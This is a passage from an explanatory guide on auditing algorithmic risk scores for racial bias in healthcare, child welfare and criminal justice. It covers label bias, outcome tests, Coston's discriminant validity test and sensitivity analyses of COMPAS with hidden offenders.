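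A harder problem is that the programme may not help the sickest patients most. An extra nurse may do little for someone with six well-controlled conditions but spare someone with one neglected condition a long stay in hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the people who would benefit most is a causal question, and that health systems avoid it by assuming that benefit rises with need. They make the same assumption in their audit. The audit shows that the score measured need poorly, but it can't show how many Black patients would have become healthier if the hospital had used a different label. The difference between the labels gives some idea of the uncertainty. Black patients make up 21.0 percent of the top group if avoidable cost is the best guide to benefit, and 26.7 percent if chronic conditions are.

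The programme could also have distorted the outcomes used to judge the score. If it worked quickly, the extra help would have reduced flare-ups among patients with high scores, making them look less needy than they were. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind. It would be harder to rule out when auditing a score that leads to a more powerful intervention, such as jail.

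Finally, the audit needed scores, race and health records for the same people. Developers usually keep large commercial algorithms secret, and outside researchers can rarely get all three kinds of data. But a hospital that buys a score already has most of the data, and can run the comparison without seeing the developer's code or training data. If it doesn't record race, it can estimate it from surnames and addresses, although the estimates work better for comparing groups than for classifying individuals. Courts have more difficulty because they can't measure offending directly, as a hospital can measure illness with a blood test.

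### The choice of comparison depends on the decision

Comparing averages at equal scores suits a programme with few places, because giving a place to one patient denies it to another. The guide describes a different case, emergency triage, in which a nurse decides who should see a doctor first. The most important error there is a missed emergency, because making a critically ill patient wait can be fatal, while seeing a patient too soon does little harm.

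Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. Resource use depends on insurance and race as well as illness. At one large medical centre, doctors and experienced nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and analysts translated the list into diagnoses, test results and other outcomes in the hospital's records. The index caught these conditions much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients. This audit again used a better outcome, but it compared the share of true emergencies the index caught for each group, rather than the outcomes of people with equal scores.

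### Whether human reviewers correct the gap

Optum's defence depends on doctors noticing when a score understates a patient's needs. The 2019 study could test this because doctors made most of the enrolment decisions. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the programme. To measure the doctors' effect, the researchers simulated a programme that took the same number of patients from each percentile of the score but chose them at random. In that simulation, 18.3 percent of the patients were Black.

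| How patients enter the programme | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 19.2 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Random choice within each percentile | 18.3 percent | 3.4 percent |
| Worst predicted health within each percentile | 26.9 percent | 6.4 percent |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2 percent | 7.6 percent |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors correct a small part of the bias, but even this may be an overstatement. The programme enrolled about 1,300 patients (counting each year separately), so the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent is about a dozen people, and it is not statistically significant in the paper's own test (P = 0.83). The last column shows that, among patients with similar scores, those whom doctors enrolled had no more chronic illness than a random selection would have had. Doctors may have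 had good reasons for their choices that the data don't show, and rules about insurance and where patients lived also affected enrolment. But there is little sign that doctors were finding the sicker patients whom the score had missed.

The hospital also asked doctors only about patients above the 55th percentile. If low past spending put an ill patient below that line, the process did not prompt anyone to review the case.

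Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, had more opportunity to correct a score because they discussed every case before seeing its score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Teams read each report and the family's history and decided whether to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, then looked at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether officials would remove the child from home within two years.

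The teams welcomed scores that matched their own view and did not question any of those scores. They found scores in the middle of the range useless. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score conflicted with their decision, they usually explained it away by saying that the model relied too much on old records, overweighted particular risks such as alcohol, or lacked context about the family. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed a decision. Both scores were high (16 and 20) and led the team to take the report more seriously. Across the sample, the scores were not significantly related to the decision to investigate.

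Workers who ignore a score keep its errors from affecting families, but they also lose any useful information it contains. The workers objected to the model's inputs and how it weighed them, so they did not correct the problem that should most worry an auditor, which is that the model predicts removal from home, itself a decision by officials. Some objections also rested on guesses, such as the mistaken assumption that the model used parents' criminal records.

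The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew researchers were recording them. It also didn't follow the children, so it can't show whether the teams were right to overrule the score.

Randomised trials elsewhere found larger effects. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. As in Douglas County, people reacted mainly to high scores. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the study found no evidence that racial disparities widened. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that giving workers a score halved the differences in harm to children by race, ethnicity, gender and income.

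Harm to children is a much better outcome for an audit than removals or investigations. Using that outcome, Grimon and Mills provide good evidence that a score can improve decisions even if its label is imperfect. But they compare workers who have a score with workers who do not, and a biased score could still be better than none. To tell whether reviewers correct label bias, we need to compare people with the same score, as in the hospital study, and see whether reviewers pick out those with greater need.

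Studies of racial gaps in decisions leave this question open too. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) finds smaller gaps when workers decide than when the algorithm decides alone. That is encouraging if the algorithm exaggerates the risk to Black children, but otherwise it could mean that workers overlook some children in danger. Only an outcome that tracks abuse more closely could show which is true.

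### Outcome tests of decisions

Economists have long used a similar-looking test on human decisions. Gary Becker proposed that if a bank discriminates against minority applicants, it will lend only to exceptionally reliable ones, who will repay more often than white borrowers. In policing, the equivalent test compares how often searches find drugs, weapons or other contraband. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

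These outcome tests can mislead because they compare averages among everyone who received a decision. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple example. Some white drivers have a 1 percent chance of carrying contraband and the others have a 75 percent chance. For Black drivers, the chances are 1 percent and 50 percent. Officers can tell the types apart and search anyone whose chance is at least 10 percent. They apply the same standard to everyone, but 75 percent of searches of white drivers succeed, compared with 50 percent for Black drivers, so the test wrongly finds discrimination against Black drivers.

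The officers' standard is the lowest level of suspicion at which they will search a driver. Only the results of searching drivers at that margin show what the standard is. The average success rate of searches also includes drivers far above the margin, and how many there are depends on how risk varies within each group. This problem, called infra-marginality, can hide discrimination or make it appear where there is none.

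Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, searched 4 percent of the Black drivers they stopped and 2 percent of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16 percent of searches of Black drivers and 13 percent of searches of white drivers. Becker's test would suggest bias against white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues instead jointly estimated each group's distribution of risk and search threshold, and concluded that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of contraband reached 6 percent and white drivers when it reached 9 percent. On this account, a larger share of the Black drivers were obviously carrying contraband, which raised the success rate of searches even though officers used a lower threshold.

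The Raleigh result is plausible but depends on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions, since different combinations of risk and threshold can produce the same search records. Gaebler and Goel (2024) note this weakness in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* and propose a simpler rule. For searches, the rule is to conclude that police discriminate against a group only if they search that group more often and find contraband less often. They prove that this conclusion is correct if one group's share of the people at each level of risk always rises or always falls as risk increases. This condition can fail when risk is much easier to judge in one group than in the other. Applied to 2.8 million police stops in California, the rule indicated widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. It would be inconclusive in Raleigh, where the group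 searched more often was also found with contraband more often.

An audit of a risk score can largely avoid infra-marginality. A hospital records every patient's score, so the auditor can compare people exactly at the threshold, as Obermeyer and colleagues did at the 97th percentile. An audit of police searches can't do this because nobody records an officer's estimate of the chance that a driver has drugs. The hospital also has outcomes for patients it did not enrol, whereas a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

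The problem returns if the auditor compares everyone above a threshold. Suppose a score measures illness perfectly for both races, and patients at the 97th percentile have four chronic conditions while those at the 99th have eight. If half of the selected Black patients and a quarter of the selected white patients are at the 99th percentile, with the rest at the 97th, the Black patients will average six conditions and the white patients five. The score would look biased even though patients with equal scores were equally ill. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* suggests comparing averages across the whole enrolled group when a graph is unclear, which can produce this error. Comparing Black and white patients within narrow bands of scores close to the threshold is safer, although each band contains fewer patients and gives a less precise estimate.

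## Testing a score against several imperfect outcomes

Courts and prisons have only flawed records of crime, but an auditor with several flawed outcome measures can still check whether a finding about the score holds for all of them. The auditor can also check whether the score predicts those outcomes better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. Both checks come from psychology. A depression questionnaire should agree with other measures of depression (convergent validity), and it should not measure anxiety instead (discriminant validity).

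### Two outcomes for federal prisoners

The US Bureau of Prisons scores the people in its custody with PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. The First Step Act of 2018 requires an annual review of the tool. The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), followed 35,136 men and 5,157 women for three years after their release in the year to September 2019. It was still the latest review on the Bureau's website in January 2026.

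PATTERN adds up points for age, criminal history, behaviour in prison and completed programmes. Each person gets two scores, with separate versions for men and women. The general score predicts any re-arrest or return to federal custody, excluding most traffic offences. The violent score predicts re-arrest for a violent offence. Eligible prisoners who rate as minimum or low risk on both scores can earn five extra days of credit towards early release for every 30 days they spend in programmes.

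The general score had an AUC of 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women over three years, compared with 0.770 and 0.745 for the violent score. Some findings about race were also the same for both outcomes. For example, both scores ranked white men more accurately than Black men (0.80 versus 0.75 for the general score, 0.79 versus 0.74 for the violent one).

The calibration results were different. The table, calculated from the review's counts, shows the share of men in each risk category who had the outcome within three years.

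| Risk category | General outcome, white men | General outcome, Black men | Violent outcome, white men | Violent outcome, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12 percent | 7 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Low | 32 percent | 30 percent | 9 percent | 12 percent |
| Medium | 63 percent | 55 percent | 19 percent | 24 percent |
| High | 80 percent | 76 percent | 32 percent | 43 percent |

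These categories are wide, so men in the same category don't all have the same score. But the pattern remained when the review's statisticians held the score constant. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to have a general outcome and 4.9 points more likely to have a violent one. Black women were 7.9 points less likely than white women to have a general outcome and 1.6 points more likely to have a violent one.

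An auditor who looked only at the general outcome would conclude that PATTERN exaggerates the risk of Black men relative to white men, while one who looked only at the violent outcome would conclude that it understates that risk. Part of the reversal may come from differences between the two scores, because the violent score gives much more weight to past violence and less to criminal history overall. Checking each score against both outcomes would help separate the effect of the scores from that of the outcomes, but the review checks each score only against its own outcome.

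### Why outcomes based on arrests tend to agree

Suppose an auditor compares two groups on several recorded outcomes that are all meant to stand in for the same offending. Leaving out mistaken arrests, the benchmark formula from the Seattle drug research applies to each outcome, so the ratio of the groups' recorded rates equals the ratio of their offending rates multiplied by the ratio of their detection rates. Two outcomes with the same detection ratio will give the same recorded ratio, even if detection is far from equal between the groups. If the recorded ratios differ, detection must be unequal for at least one of the outcomes. A difference between outcomes is therefore better evidence of unequal detection than a match is of equal detection.

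Rearrest and reconviction can agree because they share the same error. In the earlier example, 200 people offended in each of two districts, but police arrested 100 in the heavily policed district and 50 in the other. If courts convict 60 percent of those arrested in each district, there will be 60 convictions in the first and 30 in the second. Both measures then suggest twice as much offending in the first district, although the number of offenders is the same. A conviction requires an arrest (or at least an identified suspect), so both measures miss the offenders whom police never found.

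Using convictions instead of arrests helps to exclude wrongful arrests. If police arrest innocent people more often in one district and prosecutors drop those cases, a reconviction label will not count them. But the label also depends on the decisions of prosecutors, judges and defendants who plead guilty, and these may differ between groups, separate from any differences in arrests.

The National Institute of Justice acknowledges concerns about relying on arrests. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a reconviction outcome, which could reduce some of the racial differences in prediction. The review gives no date for the new outcome. If the differences did shrink, this would suggest that they came partly from arrests that led to no conviction, but it would not settle whether the score measured offending.

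Violent re-arrest overlaps with general re-arrest even more directly, because every violent re-arrest also counts as a general one. About 47 percent of the men had a general re-arrest and 19 percent had a violent one, so about two in five of the men with a general re-arrest also had a violent one. The review's one-year, two-year and three-year results overlap too. Its twelve AUCs, which range from 0.745 to 0.776, help show whether the predictions stay accurate over time, but they are far from being twelve independent checks.

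A change in policing can also affect all these outcomes at once. The next review was due to cover people released from October 2019, the first group to include people scored with PATTERN before they left prison. The National Institute of Justice warned that the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 may have changed arrest patterns during the follow-up. If police made fewer arrests, general re-arrests, violent re-arrests and reconvictions could all have fallen even if people's behaviour had not changed.

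Records of failure to appear in court have a different source of error from arrest records, because courts record missed hearings whether or not police are nearby. But missing a hearing is also a different outcome from committing a new crime. Liu and colleagues write that pretrial tools are meant to predict both. A score could predict one well and the other badly, so success with missed hearings doesn't support its use for crime. Records of missed hearings and arrests also aren't fully separate, since a judge may issue a warrant for someone who misses a hearing, and the warrant can lead to an arrest.

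### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Age strongly affects PATTERN scores. A man under 26 gets 35 points for his age on the general score, five short of medium risk, while a man over 60 gets none. This isn't necessarily wrong, because young people are re-arrested more often. But an auditor might reasonably wonder whether the score does much more than identify young people.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test for whether a score predicts the wrong quantity. Coston builds on an earlier paper with Kawakami and colleagues, *A validity perspective on evaluating the justified use of data-driven decision-making algorithms* (2023), citing it for the point that an algorithm can have this problem even when it satisfies fairness criteria. The auditor names one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for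 the target, and an impermissible outcome, which the score should not predict. The score passes if there is good evidence that it predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one.

Take COMPAS, with re-arrest as the permissible outcome and being under 25 as the impermissible one. A COMPAS score of 7 is not a probability of either, so the auditor first has to turn it into both. Using a set of cases held back for the purpose, the auditor fits

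P(outcome | score s) = 1 / (1 + exp(As + B))

separately for each outcome, with different values of A and B. This is Platt scaling, a standard method of calibration. A 7 might then become a 60 percent chance of re-arrest and a 25 percent chance of being under 25.

The next step is to compute a loss, or penalty, for each prediction about each person. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true. If the person with the 7 is 40 years old and police re-arrest him, the loss is −ln(0.60) = 0.51 for re-arrest and −ln(0.75) = 0.29 for age. The difference, age loss minus re-arrest loss, is −0.22, so for him the score predicted age better. (Squared error can replace log loss, and Coston's conclusions were the same with either.)

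The auditor then tests whether these differences tend to be positive across everyone. The null hypothesis, which is assumed unless the data contradict it, is that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one. Coston uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by absolute size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones.

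If there are several permissible outcomes, the auditor ranks all the losses for each person, with 1 for the smallest. With three permissible outcomes and one impermissible one, the impermissible outcome would have an average rank of 2.5 if the four were interchangeable. The auditor repeatedly shuffles each person's losses among the outcomes and counts how often the impermissible outcome's average rank is at least as high as it was before shuffling. A low count means the score predicts the impermissible outcome worse than the permissible ones.

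Testing several scores or several impermissible outcomes makes a pass by chance more likely. Coston corrects for this with Holm's method. With two tests and a 5 percent limit on false passes, the test with the smaller p-value passes if that value is at most 0.025. If it fails, neither test passes. If it passes, the other test also passes if its p-value is at most 0.05.

### The law school score

Coston first tried the method on data from the Law School Admission Council. The score used admission test results and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year law school grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible outcomes were gender and race, with race recorded only as white or non-white.

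Coston also tested a version trained to hide race. A second model predicts each student's race from the first model's internal representation of the student, and training penalises the first model when those predictions are correct.

| Outcome | AUC, original score | AUC, version trained to conceal race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Cumulative grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
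| Race | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The original score passed the test for gender (p close to 0). Gender was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7 percent of students and the best predicted for only 2.4 percent. The score failed the test for race (p close to 1), which was the best predicted outcome for 91 percent of students. The version trained to conceal race also failed the test for race.

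These results depended on calibrating the scores with Platt scaling. Without it, both scores would have passed the test for race, because their raw predictions were designed to predict an outcome that half of the students have, while 93 percent of the students were white. A prediction of 0.5 looks like a poor guess at race even if the score contains a lot of information about race.

### COMPAS, age and race

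For COMPAS, the AUC was 0.702 for re-arrest within two years, 0.690 for being under 25 and 0.679 for being Black. It's hard to tell from these figures alone whether such small differences are meaningful.

COMPAS failed the test for age, with a p-value of about 1.00. A simple model that Coston trained on the same data also failed. COMPAS failed the test for race too, with a p-value of 0.0255, just above the 0.025 threshold under Holm's method.

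The result for race depends too much on how the test was set up to be strong evidence. If Coston had tested only race, the threshold would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed. In an appendix to the paper, COMPAS also clearly passes a calibrated test against race, with a p-value close to 0. The result for age doesn't depend on the setup in this way, but it has a different problem.

### Outcomes with different base rates

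Some outcomes are easy to predict without any score. Because 93 percent of the law students were white, giving every student a 93 percent chance of being white produces a log loss of only 0.07 for each white student. Half of the students had first-year grades above the median, so the same approach gives everyone a 50 percent chance and a loss of 0.69.

Race would then be the best predicted outcome for about 93 percent of students, even though the predictions contained no information about individual students. This assumes that fewer than 93 percent passed the bar exam, as Coston's figures imply. The finding that race was best predicted for 91 percent of students is therefore much less striking than it sounds. The AUC of 0.89 is far better evidence that the score tracks race.

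Coston's test of family income has the same problem. About 8 percent of the students were in the highest income bracket, and the score could hardly identify them, with an AUC of 0.54. Yet the loss was lower for income than for grades for 92 percent of students, so the score failed the test. The most likely explanation is that 92 percent of the students were not in the top bracket.

Coston argues that calibrating the score separately for each outcome prevents differences in base rates from distorting the comparison. This seems only partly right, because calibration corrects predictions that are too high or too low on average, but a rare or very common outcome is still easier to guess than one that occurs about half the time.

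One way to allow for this is to compare the average losses with those of someone who knows only the base rates.

| Comparison | Advantage of the impermissible outcome, base rates only | Advantage with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Law school score: race over grades | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| COMPAS: under 25 over re-arrest | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The second column is calculated from base rates of 93 percent for being white, 50 percent for above-median grades, 21 percent for being under 25 and 45 percent for re-arrest. The third comes from Coston's appendix. The law school score widened the gap, so it added more information about race than about grades. COMPAS narrowed the gap, which suggests that it contains more information about re-arrest than about being under 25. It failed mainly because being under 25 was already much easier to predict than re-arrest from base rates alone.

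Correlations support the same conclusion. Squaring the correlation between a score and an outcome gives the share of the outcome's variation that a straight-line prediction from the score accounts for. Based on the correlations in Coston's appendix, the COMPAS score accounts for 13 percent of the variation in re-arrest, 9 percent in race and 6 percent in being under 25. The original law school score accounts for 15 percent of the variation in race and between 5 and 9 percent in the permissible outcomes. The version trained to conceal race accounts for 1 percent of the variation in race, less than for any of the three permissible outcomes, although it also failed Coston's test.

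Neither correlation nor AUC is conclusive for comparing how well a score tracks different outcomes. Correlations with very lopsided outcomes tend to be low even if the score separates the groups well. AUC depends on the cutoff the analyst uses to divide an outcome into two groups, though not directly on the base rate. Splitting grades at the median puts many students with nearly identical grades in opposite groups, and no score could rank those pairs reliably. Coston's objection that such comparisons don't account for chance is also fair, although an auditor could put a confidence interval around any of them.

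The original law school score looks bad on the loss comparison, AUC and correlation, so the concern about race is well supported. Whether the version trained to conceal race succeeded depends on the measure. The case against COMPAS on age is weak, but the comparison between re-arrest and race in the COMPAS data is reasonably fair, because both outcomes apply to about half of the defendants.

Coston questions whether COMPAS detects any risk beyond youth, not whether it may use age as an input. An auditor could also test this more directly by comparing defendants of the same age to see whether those with higher scores have more re-arrests. Past offences would probably explain much of any remaining difference, since earlier research that Coston cites found that simple models using only age and past offences predict re-arrest about as well as more complicated ones.

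### What a failed test means

The test limits false passes to 5 percent but does not limit false failures. A good score can fail because the sample is too small, so Coston describes a failure as inconclusive.

Suppose auditors test 100 scores. Half of them predict the permissible outcome better, but the samples are so small that only 40 percent of these good scores pass. Thirty good scores will then fail, along with at least 95 percent of the bad ones, or about 48, so nearly two in five of the failed scores will be good. Coston warns against confusing the chance that a bad score fails (at least 95 percent) with the chance that a failed score is bad (about 61 percent in this example).

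Coston first suggests a larger sample. That would help with a p-value such as 0.0255, but probably not with one close to 1, because a value that high means the losses already point clearly in the other direction. For COMPAS and age, the uncertainty is about what the comparison of losses means, and more data on the same outcomes would not resolve that.

If a score keeps failing, Coston advises its developers to reconsider what they are predicting and whether another label would suit the purpose better. They should not keep adjusting the model until it passes, because after enough attempts one version may pass by luck.

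### What a passed test means

A pass shows only that the score predicts the permissible outcome better than the impermissible one. It doesn't show that the permissible outcome is a good measure of the target. Coston says this about re-arrest in particular, and uses it in the COMPAS example only to illustrate the method. (The COMPAS data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, so even a clear pass might not apply to everyone the tool scores.)

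Lum and Shah's hypothetical court shows how badly a pass on Coston's test could mislead. Black and white defendants in this court offend at the same rate, but a score that predicts re-arrest perfectly flags half of the Black defendants and only a quarter of the white ones. The score has no loss on re-arrest, the permissible outcome. If there are equal numbers of Black and white defendants, two thirds of the people flagged are Black, as are 40 percent of those not flagged, so the score predicts race imperfectly. With enough cases, it would easily pass the test for race.

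A score does better on this test if it predicts the permissible outcome more accurately, which here includes predicting whom police catch. The auditor might add reconviction as a second permissible outcome. But if courts convicted the same share of arrested people from each group, the bias in arrests would carry over into convictions, and the two outcomes would appear to support each other.

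## How much hidden error would overturn an audit's finding

If every available outcome shares the same error, an auditor can still use sensitivity analysis to find how large the error would have to be to change the audit's conclusion. The auditor assumes that some people offended without being arrested, recomputes the audit counting them as offenders, and raises their number until the conclusion changes. The finding is fragile if a handful of hidden offenders would change it, but it can stand despite the flawed label if changing it would take more than anyone thinks plausible.

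### Sixty hidden offenders

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people had no new arrest, and that the score flagged 150 of the 600 as high risk. The false positive rate is 25 percent. Now suppose that 60 of the 600 committed an offence without being arrested. Removing them from the calculation leaves 540 people. The rate falls to 16.7 percent (90 of 540) if the score flagged all 60, and rises to 27.8 percent (150 of 540) if it flagged none of them.

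So the true rate depends on how many of the hidden offenders the score flagged, as well as how many there are. It stays at 25 percent if the score flagged 15 of the 60, falls if it flagged more and rises if it flagged fewer. A useful score should flag offenders more often than other people, so the rate is more likely to fall.

Suppose the auditor had concluded that the score treats this group worse than another group, whose false positive rate is known to be 20 percent. If the score flagged every hidden offender, 38 of them would overturn that conclusion. If it flagged half of them, more than 100 hidden offenders would be needed, and if it flagged only a quarter, no number would be enough.

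Hidden offenders also change the false negative rate. Suppose the score missed 120 of the 400 people who had a new arrest, or 30 percent. Adding the 60 hidden offenders puts the true rate between 26 and 39 percent. The false negative rate falls only if the score flagged more than 70 percent of the hidden offenders, while the false positive rate rises only if it flagged fewer than 25 percent of them. Hidden offending therefore can't raise the false positive rate while lowering the false negative rate.

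### COMPAS with hidden offenders

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out this kind of analysis for risk scores. Their sensitivity parameter, α, is the share of a group who are hidden offenders, so α is 0.06 in the example. Let p be the share of the group with no new arrest and a high score, and q the share with no new arrest and a low score. They prove that

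(p − α) / (p + q − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ p / (p + q − α).

The researchers make two assumptions that they admit are implausible: that police never arrest an innocent person, and that hidden offenders exist only among white defendants. The second is less implausible if α stands for how much more hidden offending there is among white defendants than among Black defendants. A supplement to the paper shows how to drop this second assumption.

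If α is 0.12, Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data offend equally often, despite their different re-arrest rates. The last column below shows the formulas' results for ProPublica's counts at that value.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants, as recorded | White defendants, α = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45 percent | 23 percent | 5 to 29 percent |
| False negative rate | 28 percent | 48 percent | 37 to 60 percent |
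| Share of higher scorers who offended | 63 percent | 59 percent | 59 to 94 percent |

Both gaps in error rates that ProPublica reported keep their direction even if Black and white defendants reoffend equally often. This counters a common reply to ProPublica, that the gaps were a by-product of different re-arrest rates. At least one gap must then also be wider than ProPublica reported. The gap in false positives is wider if COMPAS flagged more than 23 percent of the white defendants who reoffended without being re-arrested, and the gap in false negatives is wider if it flagged fewer than 52 percent of them. Any possible percentage meets at least one of these conditions.

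Northpointe's finding that a high score meant the same thing for both groups is much less secure. With α at 0.12, there would be about 294 hidden white offenders. If COMPAS had flagged more than 33 of them, then among defendants with higher scores, white defendants would have been more likely to offend than Black defendants.

The hidden offenders could also be Black. By the same formula, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall to the recorded rate for white defendants only if at least 502 Black defendants, or 14 percent, were hidden offenders and COMPAS had flagged all of them. So it would take a good deal of error in either direction to overturn ProPublica's finding about false positives.

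The bounds are less helpful for the AUC, which was about 0.69 for both groups. If α is 0.05, the true AUC for white defendants is between 0.63 and 0.76. If α is 0.12, it could be anywhere from 0.51, which is almost useless, to 0.84, which would be excellent for a tool of this kind.

### When calibration fails

Fogliato and colleagues also tested calibration by checking whether race helps to predict the outcome once the score is known. In the COMPAS data, race does not help to predict re-arrest. If the outcome is offending instead, the score could fail the test at an α of 0.04, depending on which white defendants are the hidden offenders. At an α of 0.07, it fails regardless of which defendants they are, but this would mean that police missed about 15 percent of white offenders and no Black ones.

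A different test compares the groups at each of the ten COMPAS scores. It fails with only 20 hidden offenders if all of them have a score of 8. If no more than a tenth of white offenders at any score can be hidden, the test fails with 30. These numbers are small partly because the researchers put the hidden offenders where they would affect the result most, and partly because the test fails once the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The data therefore can't rule out miscalibration for offending, but these results don't show that it is likely.

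The Pennsylvania analysis works in the opposite direction because it starts with a score that appears biased. The state's Commission on Sentencing had reported that its risk tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have the tool, so they built their own from the Commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006 and tested it on 55,031 of them. White offenders had fewer new arrests than Black offenders with equal scores, so this tool also seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk.

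If α is between 0.03 and 0.13, this score could be calibrated to offending after all. Above that range, it could underestimate the risk of white offenders. In the test that compares the groups score by score, the bias disappears if as few as 1,001 white offenders reoffended without being arrested. Since 13,552 white offenders had a new arrest, police would need to have missed only 6.9 percent of all white reoffenders.

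Someone who took the original finding at face value would lower white offenders' scores. A fairly small racial difference in detection would make that a mistake. The evidence from Seattle makes such a difference easy to believe for drug crimes. It is harder to believe for assaults known to police, which more often lead to an arrest when the offender is white.

### Narrowing the range with assumptions

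Bounds like these are wide because they allow for any pattern of hidden offending. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents software for measuring how much each assumption narrows them. The auditor draws a causal graph (a diagram of which variables can affect which) and sets a limit on how often the proxy may differ from the target. A solver searches for the lowest and highest values of a fairness measure that fit the data and the assumptions. On COMPAS, the software reproduced the earlier bounds exactly.

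If every white offender has the same chance of arrest, hidden offenders will resemble arrested ones, and COMPAS will have flagged 52 percent of them. With α at 0.12, the white false negative rate would then stay at 48 percent and the false positive rate would be 16 percent. Without that assumption, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 5 to 29 percent. But the assumption is probably false, since arrest rates differ so much between cities and offences. Fawkes and colleagues sensibly advise starting with few assumptions and adding them one at a time, so that the auditor can see which one produces the result.

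They also trained models on 14 standard datasets to satisfy various fairness measures, then calculated how badly each model could actually violate its measure as errors in the data increased. Predictive parity, which compares how often flagged people have the outcome, was the most sensitive to these errors. In one income dataset, the gap in error rates could be as large as mathematically possible if 5 percent of the labels were wrong and 5 percent of people were missing from the data. These are worst cases, and real errors are unlikely to fall in the most damaging places.

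Demographic parity, which requires the score to flag the same share of each group, was the most robust measure. It doesn't use the outcome, so errors in the label can't affect it. This robustness isn't a reason to prefer demographic parity, because a score that flagged people at random would also satisfy it.

### Estimating hidden offences from surveys

An auditor can also replace assumptions about the amount of hidden offending with estimates. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) does this for 10,000 people with criminal records in Harris County, Texas. It uses arrest rates, meaning the share of offences that lead to arrest, for each type of offence by age, sex and race. These rates come from two national surveys, one of crime victims and one in which people report their own drug use and drink-driving. Dividing a group's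 arrests by its arrest rate gives an estimate of its offences. If a group has 100 arrests and an arrest rate of 5 percent, it committed about 2,000 offences, of which 1,900 are hidden.

The researchers then distributed the hidden offences among people in the group, partly at random and partly according to their past arrests. Finally, they compared the risk scores of Black and white people of similar age and the same sex, matching them first on arrests and then on estimated offences. The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were, as a percentage of each tool's range.

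| Tool | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The survey data nearly guarantee the direction of this result. If they show that police arrest Black offenders more often, then a Black person and a white person with the same number of offences will tend to have different numbers of arrests, and the tools count arrests. The study adds an estimate of the size of the effect.

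That estimate depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. The first, λ, is the share of all offences committed by people who already have a record. The researchers set it to 1 in their main results, which assumes that nobody else offends. The second, ω, controls how strongly hidden offences cluster among people with more arrests, and the researchers know of no public data that could determine it. The gap between Black and white people changed little when they varied λ from 0.3 to 1 and ω from 1 to 10. But they tested only racial differences in arrest rates larger than those in the surveys, so the analysis doesn't show how small the difference would have to be for the gap to vanish. The results for Hispanic people were unstable, probably because the victim survey had too little data on them.

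*Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the project, reported less clear-cut results. Among people with the same low score, Black people were estimated to have committed fewer offences than white people. Among people with the same high score, the difference depended strongly on ω. These results don't contradict the later ones, because the 2023 study compares the scores of people with the same offences, whereas the 2022 paper compares the offences of people with the same score, as an outcome-based audit does. Both use only past offences, so neither shows how well the tools predict future ones.

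### Correcting the predictions

Sensitivity analysis examines how wrong a score might be without changing it, while other methods try to correct the score. The correction given earlier, (P(A | x) − f) / (d − f), requires the detection rate d and the rate of mistaken records f. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) shows how to recover both rates from two "anchors", points where the analyst knows the true risk.

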